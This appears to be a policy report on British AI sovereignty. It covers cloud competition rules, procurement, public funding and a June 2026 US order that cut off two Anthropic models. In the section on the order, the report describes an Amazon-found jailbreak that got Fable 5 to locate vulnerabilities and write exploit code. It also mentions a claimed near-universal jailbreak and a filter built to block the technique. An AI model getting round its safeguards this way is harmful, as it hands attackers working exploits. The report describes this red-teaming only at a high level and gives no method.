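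An investigation by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the competition regulator, found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switch cloud provider, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The CMA concluded in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) that competition "is not working well". Amazon and Microsoft each have between 30 and 40 per cent of the market. Cloud spending has grown by nearly 30 per cent a year since 2020.

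The regulator found three main obstacles. Cloud companies charge customers egress fees to move their data out. The clouds also work differently, so software built for one may need rewriting for another. And Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, which makes that software expensive to run anywhere else.

In March 2026 the CMA decided against a formal investigation of the two companies' clouds and accepted voluntary commitments instead. Under these commitments, listed in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), customers who want to leave pay no egress fees for at least 180 days, and both companies promised to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. According to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, they also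 agreed to extend some standards from the EU's Data Act to Britain, so British customers will benefit from a law on which Britain had no vote.

*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun linking their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across several clouds and to move whole systems. It will review the matter again in spring 2027.

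Critics doubt that this will change much. Mark Boost, who runs Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Microsoft and Amazon, said that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact", according to IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Hogg and Bulla (2026) argued in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that abolishing egress fees does little for competition and that lawmakers should tackle how large providers bundle their products.

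A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a hospital trust keeps 100 terabytes of records in one cloud. At an assumed 6p a gigabyte, moving them out would cost £6,000, and copying them over a connection of one gigabit a second would take just over nine days. Rewriting and retesting the software that uses the records might take five engineers six months. At £80,000 a year each, that comes to £200,000, more than 30 times the transfer fee. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce this work to some degree, so adopting AI could eventually make it easier to leave a cloud company.

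The CMA is being tougher on Microsoft's business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA set binding rules for the company. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products covered by the proposal (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). One of the CMA's first checks would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products are open to others. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*).

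These measures protect customers from high prices and poor service more than from foreign governments, since Amazon and Microsoft are both American. But easier switching is also a necessary step for customers who want to move to a British or European provider.

### The agreements with AI companies

ai@cam describes memoranda of understanding between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere and Nvidia. They cover matters such as AI in the public sector, talent, security research and the companies' plans to expand in Britain. ai@cam counts all four as American, but Cohere is based in Toronto, which makes it the sort of middle-power supplier that could be useful if American models became unavailable.

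ai@cam's complaint is that these agreements give Britain access to AI without building its own capacity. It would prefer them to require the transfer of knowledge and joint development programmes. The memoranda aren't binding, so they don't oblige any ministry to buy anything. The risk comes later, if a department tries one company's model under a friendly agreement, designs a service around it and never tests a rival.

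OpenAI began offering in October 2025 to store British customers' data in Britain. As with data centres, the data's location does not determine which country's law applies to the company holding it.

Reeves added another link between the government and AI companies at the June summit, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give the new AI Economics Institute, chaired by the economist Simon Johnson, information about how people in Britain use AI. The companies can see things that surveys miss, such as which tasks people give to a model. But they also sell the models, so the institute should check their information against ONS surveys before ministers use it to decide how fast Britain should adopt AI.

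### When the state may favour a British bidder

Reeves promised that the state would not be neutral about who makes what it buys, and that officials would get guidance on when they can favour British companies on national security grounds. The Procurement Act 2023, which has applied to most new public contracts outside Scotland since February 2025, limits how much they can favour those companies.

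Britain belongs to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, as do the United States, the EU, Japan and Canada. Members open many of their larger public contracts to one another's companies, and the Act forbids British buyers from discriminating against companies with these rights. China isn't a member, so officials can turn away a Chinese supplier more easily than an American one. The agreement also prevents a government from treating a local company worse because it has foreign owners, so in an ordinary contract a ministry could not reject DeepMind just because Google owns it.

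| Type of contract | Can officials favour a British company? |
|---|---|
| Small, below about £135,000 for central government | Yes, they can reserve it for suppliers in Britain |
| Larger, for ordinary goods or services | Not over companies from countries with treaty rights |
| Research and development that benefits the public | Often, because the Act exempts many such contracts |
| Necessary for national security | Yes, if the security reason is genuine |

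The national security exemption gives ministers the most freedom, but it is easier to justify for a military network than for a hospital appointment system. Clear guidance could help cautious officials, who know that a losing bidder may take them to court. If ministers stretched the exemption to cover most AI, other countries might use their own exemptions against British companies.

Officials don't need an exemption to require every bidder, British or American, to supply a tested backup that keeps working if the main model becomes unavailable, as long as the requirement is proportionate to the contract. An American company could win by offering an open-weight model as the backup, and the hospital would still be safer.

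The EU has advanced measures to curb the use of American clouds for sensitive government data, according to The Next Web. Britain could do something similar for a small set of critical records, though buyers would first have to find other providers with enough capacity.

### The £100 million competition

On 31 August 2026 Healey launched the first contests in a £100 million scheme for British AI companies. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes four:

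- **Health:** AI that automates routine work, coordinates care and supports decisions in the NHS.
- **Computing:** technology that makes AI infrastructure more efficient.
- **Defence:** secure ways to connect military data with frontier AI.
- **Security:** tools for testing AI agents and managing the risks they create.

Small companies often lose public contracts because they lack the turnover, cash or track record of larger rivals. The scheme addresses some of these problems directly. The state can pay companies upfront, and they keep the intellectual property, so a company that builds a tool for one hospital can sell it to hospitals abroad.

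Its formal name is the Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme. The "R&D" is probably there because the research exemption would let the government limit the contests to British companies. But a contract to introduce the winning tool across the whole NHS would usually be an ordinary purchase, so American companies could bid for it. The British company would at least have evidence that its product works, which it might not have had otherwise.

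The scheme's budget is small compared with what the state already spends. £100 million is about 0.6 per cent of the £17.7 billion in the Computer Weekly analysis, and the later budget of £180 million is about 1 per cent. The scheme would have far more effect if departments used its results to decide where some of their ordinary spending goes.

The contests also support British companies more than British models. The defence contest asks for ways to use frontier AI, which is currently mostly American. A British company could win and build an excellent tool that still leaves the Ministry of Defence relying on an American model. The state could reduce this risk by asking entrants to show that their tools work with at least two models from different countries. It should also retain the right to keep using each tool if its maker is sold or closes.

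### Two warnings and the cost of refusing the best tools

In September Mike Bracken, the founder of the Government Digital Service, the team that built gov.uk under his leadership, warned that Britain risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign companies. He argued that organisations seldom lose control suddenly, but give it up "one reasonable decision at a time". Bracken co-founded Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments and large organisations on digital services, so he could gain business if they took his advice. But the ONS figures on free and ready-made software fit his account. A manager who chooses a ready-made tool isn't making a mistake, and isn't responsible for how many others have made the same choice.

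Woollacott (2026) reported in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* that UKAI, which represents more than 270 British AI businesses, considered the government's approach too fragmented. In October it called for Healey's Budget to include a dedicated plan for sovereign AI. UKAI's members would probably win some of the resulting contracts. "Vassal state" is an exaggeration for a country that can regulate Microsoft and block takeovers, but the complaint about fragmentation is fair. Bridge AI, the £100 million competition and the CMA's cloud work all affect which AI a hospital buys, and they belong to different parts of government.

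The large suppliers reply that customers choose them for their scale, security and low cost. Cawley's *'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'* (2026) reported that most Britons now regard dependence on foreign technology as a national security issue, but presented the case against going it alone. In June, Kendall made a related argument against calls to "pause AI", saying a pause would leave others to exploit the technology.

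At the low end of the OECD's range, each year of delay in adopting AI would leave annual output about £12 billion lower than it could have been, or 24 times the Sovereign AI fund's original budget. That estimate is for doing without AI altogether. A hospital that chose a slightly weaker model over the best one would keep most of the benefit, so the loss depends on how much worse the alternative is at that particular job. The difference may be trivial for summarising routine notes, but it could matter a great deal for finding flaws in the software that runs a power station.

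Britain could heed both warnings and still use American AI. Bracken's argument is strongest as a reason for organisations to keep control of how their systems are put together, so that they can choose an American model today and replace it next year.

### How to make it easier to leave

Data is the simplest place to start. A hospital should keep its own copy of patients' records in a format that other systems can read, the instructions it has written for the model, and the corrections doctors have made to the model's summaries. The corrections are easy to forget, but they show what a good summary looks like in that hospital, which a new supplier would otherwise have to learn from scratch.

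The hospital also needs to be able to replace its models. Its software should send every request through one connection that the hospital controls, so that engineers can change the model behind it without rebuilding everything else. Each new model will make different mistakes, so engineers could look for them before the hospital relies on it by testing it on, say, 500 old cases with known answers, including patients with rare allergies.

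Some of this work has begun. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025), by a data scientist at the Department for Business and Trade, discusses departments running models on systems they manage themselves. That removes the model's developer from the daily service, though "self-hosted" software may still run on rented American machines. Doubleword's £2 million contract to provide open-weight models on British infrastructure deals with that problem too.

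Exit terms are easiest to get before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract. A hospital could ask for six months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model, a fixed price during that time, and help with the move. The 180 days without egress fees would cover about the same period. In *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in*, former government IT official Bill McCluggage (2026) called for a roadmap from the regulator, the CMA, to prevent lock-in when public bodies buy cloud services. A common set of terms would help small councils most, since they have little bargaining power and few specialist lawyers.

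All this costs money, and an organisation that never has to leave its supplier may feel the money was wasted. Ministers could limit the expense by requiring these measures only for services where a failure would quickly hurt people. Once a year, each of those services could test its backup by switching off its main model on a quiet Sunday. The government could then publish the share that passed alongside its AI adoption figures.

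## The June 2026 US order that cut off two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, three months after Reeves's lecture, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using the two newest models made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude assistant. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, which gave British organisations an unplanned test of their backups. Britain reportedly asked the US for an exemption and didn't get one.

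### From release to return

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers could exploit them. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* puts the number of partners at about 50. Some reports date Mythos 5 to April, probably because they confuse it with an earlier preview.

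The US directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Washington time (10:21pm in Britain) on a Friday. It covered any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans in Britain could in principle have kept access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

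| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US issues the directive, and Anthropic switches both models off |
| 26 June | The US approves the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
| 30 June | The US lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, and Anthropic announces that access to both models is restored |

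Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, six times as long as it had been on sale. Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend access to its other partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic's update on 1 July announced the return of both models but did not mention the foreign partners.

### The security concern and Anthropic's objection

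In its letter, the US government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing that other models couldn't do. It tested this by giving the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that new releases would more or less stop if the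 US applied the same standard to everyone.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the company had also described these models as unusually dangerous. The two claims are compatible if the danger lies in what the model can do without safeguards and the jailbreak unlocked only a small, harmless part of that. This is roughly Anthropic's account, and the fact that weaker models could do the same work supports it.

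Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the Trump administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After that refusal, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge found that the government's measures seemed designed to punish it. After the June order, Hegseth boasted on X that his department had already thrown Anthropic out.

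Revenge does not fully explain the order, however. In the same month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Washington also lifted the controls on Anthropic after the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The motive made no practical difference to British customers, because a quarrel between Americans can cut off a service as completely as a real threat can.

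### Who in Britain lost access

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that "the most advanced AI in the world was cut off for everyone in Britain", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. That was true, but few people can have come to rely on a model in three days, which is why Key (2026) called the disruption minimal in the New Statesman article *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*.

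The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* gives a more alarming account. It says hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and suddenly lost it, but it names no such organisation and gives no source. Some researchers may well have lost a tool mid-experiment, but it is much harder to believe that a hospital had bought Fable 5, checked that it was safe and reorganised its clinics around it between Tuesday and Friday.

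The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more to the few organisations that had it, because they were using it to find weaknesses in software. If any of them were British, they had to wait while attackers kept using the tools they already had. The number of British organisations affected is not publicly known.

### Britain's request for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government reportedly spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. The Telegraph quoted an unnamed source who said there was "zero chance" of that happening. The Next Web describes the source as close to President Trump, while City AM says only that the source was familiar with the matter. Both were retelling the Telegraph report, so they don't confirm each other.

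Two other details also come from unnamed sources. Officials reportedly expected the US to lift the restriction for everyone rather than for individual allies, and it did. The original aim was reportedly to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether while officials assessed them, not to single out Britain or Europe. This would explain why an exemption was so hard to get, because restoring one ally's access would have defeated that aim.

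Ministers said more about the lesson they drew from the order than about the talks. Narayan said the order showed why Britain needs "sovereign AI capability" and linked this need to defence, since the most capable models now have uses in drones and cyber security. Peter Kyle, the business secretary, spoke of speeding up innovation at home. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether relying on American companies in health, education and security had made Britain vulnerable. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that Britain was building strength in technologies "that no one else can do without", but Computer Weekly reported that she didn't directly address the question about national security.

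The government had reason to expect such an order. Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, predicted in her 2019 doctoral thesis that states would use export controls to restrict AI companies on security grounds, according to Key. Key also noted that Britain's Tech Prosperity Deal with the US, which was meant to bring the two countries closer on technology, was still on hold.

Other allies were in the same position. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single supplier for critical infrastructure. At the G7 summit in France, President Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to the best models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). An unnamed source quoted in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access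 deal for trusted allies* said the partners could be countries or companies. If the US gave trusted status to British banks and defence firms but not to Britain as a whole, the banks would keep their models but a hospital could still lose its own.

### What the contracts gave British customers

A British customer who lost Fable 5 probably had little claim against Anthropic. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) cites research from Queen Mary University of London on AI companies' standard terms, most of which put the risk on the customer. Many suppliers can suspend a service when the law requires it, and some can change the list of countries they serve mid-contract.

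Standard terms also often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside a company's control that excuses it from doing what it promised. The customer usually still has to pay. If a British firm paid a flat £30,000 a month for access to one model and lost it for 19 days of a 30-day month, it would pay £19,000 for nothing. Most of Anthropic's customers lost less than that in June because they still had its other models, but they might have paid extra for the best one.

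Bristows suggests that customers ask the supplier to promise proper notice, an effort to work around any disruption and a quick return to service. The customer could also ask for the right to leave without a penalty if the best models become unavailable, or for a lower fee while it has to use a weaker one. The contract could make the supplier responsible for finding out whether it needs an export permit and for obtaining it. In Bristows' experience, suppliers will negotiate if a deal is large or strategic enough. The NHS could qualify if it buys as a whole, though a single hospital might not.

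These terms would limit the financial loss but wouldn't restore access to the model. Mishcon de Reya therefore treats the order as a matter of resilience as well as contract law, especially for banks, healthcare providers and operators of critical infrastructure. It expects regulators to ask these organisations what happens if a frontier model becomes unavailable at 48 hours' notice or less; Anthropic itself reportedly had 90 minutes.

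Anthropic might have been able to challenge the order in court. Export lawyers told Reuters that the order's legal basis was doubtful, because customers use a model remotely and nothing is physically exported. But a lawsuit could have taken months, and a British hospital that relied on the model would have been without it until a judge intervened.

### Would the March plan have helped?

None of the main tools in Reeves's plan would have kept Fable 5 running in Britain, though some could have made it easier to use an alternative.

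| Part of the plan | Would it have kept Fable 5 available? | Could it help in a similar case? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in Britain | No, because Anthropic controlled the model wherever it ran | Yes, by running a substitute |
| Stakes in start-ups | No | Yes, if a company supplies a substitute or makes switching easier |
| AI chip purchases | No | Slightly, by adding capacity for a substitute |
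| Quantum computers | No | No |
| Leverage over Washington | Very unlikely | Perhaps, if the US singled Britain out |

The data centres would be useful only if they already had another model installed. By 12 June the Sovereign AI fund had announced investments in Callosum, Ineffable Intelligence and Isomorphic Labs, none of which sold a general-purpose model that could replace Fable 5. The state did not award its first contracts for British AI chips until December, and those chips could not have run Fable 5 either.

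Leverage is the part of the plan meant for a dispute with another government. Britain's best asset at the time was probably the AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. According to Holly (2026), in *Britain needs domestic AI power now or risks becoming a US vassal*, published by the website ConservativeHome, the institute had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", a method that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic said that no tester had found one. Holly argues that this expertise earned Britain no favours when the order came.

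More bargaining power might not have helped either. More than 80 cyber security leaders, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the controls. A trade association that represents Amazon, Apple and Google objected to them in a separate letter, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. These companies matter far more to the US economy than any British supplier is likely to, and they had to wait for Fable 5 too.

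### Older models and other American suppliers

For most of Anthropic's customers, the easiest substitute was Opus 4.8, the model they had used the week before. It was already familiar as a stand-in because Fable 5 was designed to pass it some requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. A hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise patients' notes could have gone back to Opus 4.8 with few problems, and some hospitals may never have switched.

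Going back to Opus 4.8 worked because the order named only two models. It would have failed if Washington had suspended Anthropic's whole business, or if Anthropic had already retired Opus 4.8. Going back also gets harder with time. A company that had spent a year designing its work around Fable 5 might find that Opus 4.8 couldn't do some of the tasks it now relied on AI to do.

Switching to OpenAI or Google protects against more kinds of trouble, such as a technical fault or a bankruptcy, but much less against action by the US government. Suppose each American supplier has a 5 per cent chance of a long interruption in any year for reasons of its own. If those reasons are unrelated, the chance that two suppliers both fail in the same year is 0.25 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the US government restricts all American models at once, the risk of losing both rises to about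 2.25 per cent, nine times as much, and adding a third American supplier would hardly reduce it.

The numbers are invented, but the restriction on GPT-5.6 shows that the shared risk is real. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported that restriction. For a few days in late June, an ordinary British company could use neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's. It could still use GPT-5.5, so the cut-off affected the newest models and not American AI in general.

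### Open-weight models, most of them Chinese

An open-weight model is the strongest protection against an order of this kind, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy from abroad. Anthropic's tests were somewhat encouraging, because the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could do everything that had prompted the order. But the tests are weak evidence of how it compares with Fable 5 on harder tasks.

The best open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A hospital that had to switch to it in early December would have had a model roughly as good as the best closed ones available in early September, which would be a nuisance at worst for summarising notes. The gap is wider in some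 fields. In October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cyber security, where a defender may need a model at least as good as the attacker's.

Some British organisations, such as hospitals and ministries, will not want to use a Chinese model. If it runs on isolated British machines, it can't send patients' notes to Beijing. But its developer may have trained it to give slanted answers on political subjects, and it might write code with weaknesses that are hard to spot. The AI Security Institute could look for such problems, though no test can rule them all out. A model that only summarises notes, with a doctor supervising, would be a smaller risk than one that writes software for the electricity grid.

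American policy could affect this fallback too. TechRepublic reported that the US government was considering a blacklist of DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. A blacklist would not delete copies already in Britain, but it could deter British companies with American customers from using them. The Chinese developers could also stop publishing new versions, and the British copies would then fall further behind each month.

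Western models are an alternative. On Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders. A downloaded copy would also keep working despite an order from Washington. European and Canadian developers might be easier to trust. An organisation could keep one Chinese and one Western model, test both on its own work, and choose between them when it had to.

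Britain was already moving slightly in this direction. On 11 June, the day before the order, Narayan announced funding to give open-source AI developers access to computing power (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*).

### The case for a British or allied frontier model

Many people in British technology and politics concluded that the country needs a leading model of its own. The Startup Coalition, a lobby group for young companies, made the case in *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*. It rejected the usual comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that shocked the US in 1957, as too mild. It argued that Britain could still run its factories and defend itself without reaching the moon, but might be unable to do either if it lost access to AI.

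Holly worried that if the US rationed other countries' access to AI, British companies that build on American models would have nothing to sell. *Europe 2031*, a report that a group of European researchers and investors happened to publish in the same week as the order, predicts a similar shortage once demand for AI exceeds what the world's computers can supply. According to Key, the report argues that only a coalition of several middle powers, including Britain, could keep enough leverage to avoid being shut out. It also predicted that Britain's membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would put it in the top tier for American AI, but that membership made no difference in June.

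The order supports this reading in that it showed the US will cut off a close ally without warning, even when the two have no quarrel. The next interruption could last longer or cover models that British hospitals have used for years.

But a British model would be useful insurance only if it was better than the open-weight models that anyone can download, or if people trusted it more. Beating them on quality would be very expensive. Britain would need far more computing power than its public machines have, and would have to keep training new models, because one that led the world in June might be worse than the free ones by Christmas.

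Competing on trust costs less than competing on performance. Cosine announced its Lumen Sovereign model on 8 June, four days before the order. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, calls it a frontier model and lists BT, HSBC and BAE among the companies that have signed up. That description is generous, given how little supercomputer time Cosine has. But a bank or an arms company could have good reasons to choose a weaker model if it knows who trained the model and on what data.

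### The case for contingency plans

The other reading is that Britain lost two very new models for less than three weeks and had plenty of substitutes, so it should plan for interruptions rather than build a rival to Anthropic. Key warned that panic makes people more likely to accept somebody else's vision of the future, such as an investor's plans for new data centres. Mary Mesaglio of the research company Gartner advised organisations to design systems that let them change models, according to Computer Weekly.

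Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best AI is worth £20 billion a year to Britain and that a tested backup would preserve 90 per cent of this. With the backup, losing access to the best AI would cost Britain £2 billion a year instead of £20 billion.

| Length of the cut-off | Loss with a backup | Loss without one |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days | About £100 million | About £1 billion |
| One year | £2 billion | £20 billion |

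The programme that technology executives proposed in September would cost £4 billion a year. Purely as insurance against a cut-off, it would be poor value for a country with good backups, because even a year-long cut-off would cost only half as much. For a country with no backups, ten or eleven weeks without AI would cost as much as a year of the programme. Building the backups first therefore makes sense whichever reading is right. The case for a frontier model would then depend on other benefits, such as jobs and expertise, or on a belief that the backups will get much worse.

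If open-weight developers stopped publishing while closed models kept improving, a backup that preserved 90 per cent of the value this year might preserve only 50 per cent in a few years. The government could measure the gap between open-weight and closed models every few months on tasks that matter to Britain, and agree with allies in advance how large it would have to be before they paid for a model together.

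People also disagree about how likely a deliberate cut-off is. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reports that a House of Lords Library paper in July quoted Matthias Bauer, an economist at a Brussels think tank, who was "highly sceptical" that Trump would use a digital kill switch against Europe or Britain. The June order does not contradict his view, since Britain was apparently not the target. The article also mentions a 2025 case in which US sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, led to the loss of his Microsoft email. That cut-off was deliberate, but it affected one official, which is far less drastic than cutting off a country.

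The evidence from June favours making contingency plans the first priority. It is weaker evidence that such plans will always be enough, because Britain was lucky with the timing. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 a year earlier, many more systems would have been using it when the order came.

### What changed in British policy

The order changed the debate in Westminster more than the budget. In July the House of Commons science and technology committee said the US restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026).

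When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister that month, Narayan kept responsibility for AI and began to attend cabinet, with jobs in the Cabinet Office and the business department. This gave AI more weight in government, though Burnham may have promoted him for other reasons. The Sovereign AI fund and the hardware plan predate the order. Healey's extra money for the fund came four months after the order, but neither he nor Reeves proposed a state-backed frontier model.

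The most relevant practical step was Doubleword's December contract to supply the government with open-weight models. No known general rule requires hospitals or other essential services to keep a tested backup. Such a rule would have been the most direct response to the June cutoff and one of the cheapest.

### Later limits on access

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to work more closely with Washington. It will give US officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test them before release. This could prevent another sudden withdrawal, but it also lets the US government raise objections before anyone in Britain has seen the model.

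On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Financial Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received the model for testing, although similar American organisations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The company did not explain why. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says that British officials suspected the US government was involved, and that the institute's access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies.

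The exclusion was partial. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its public release, and was still working with Anthropic.

If Britain never receives a model, no hospital service fails, as one might when a model already in use stops working, so a backup has nothing to replace. But American companies may be able to find and repair weaknesses in their software months before British ones can. Early access for the institute would reduce that disadvantage, because its staff would know what the new model can do and could warn British hospitals and power companies which systems to fix first.
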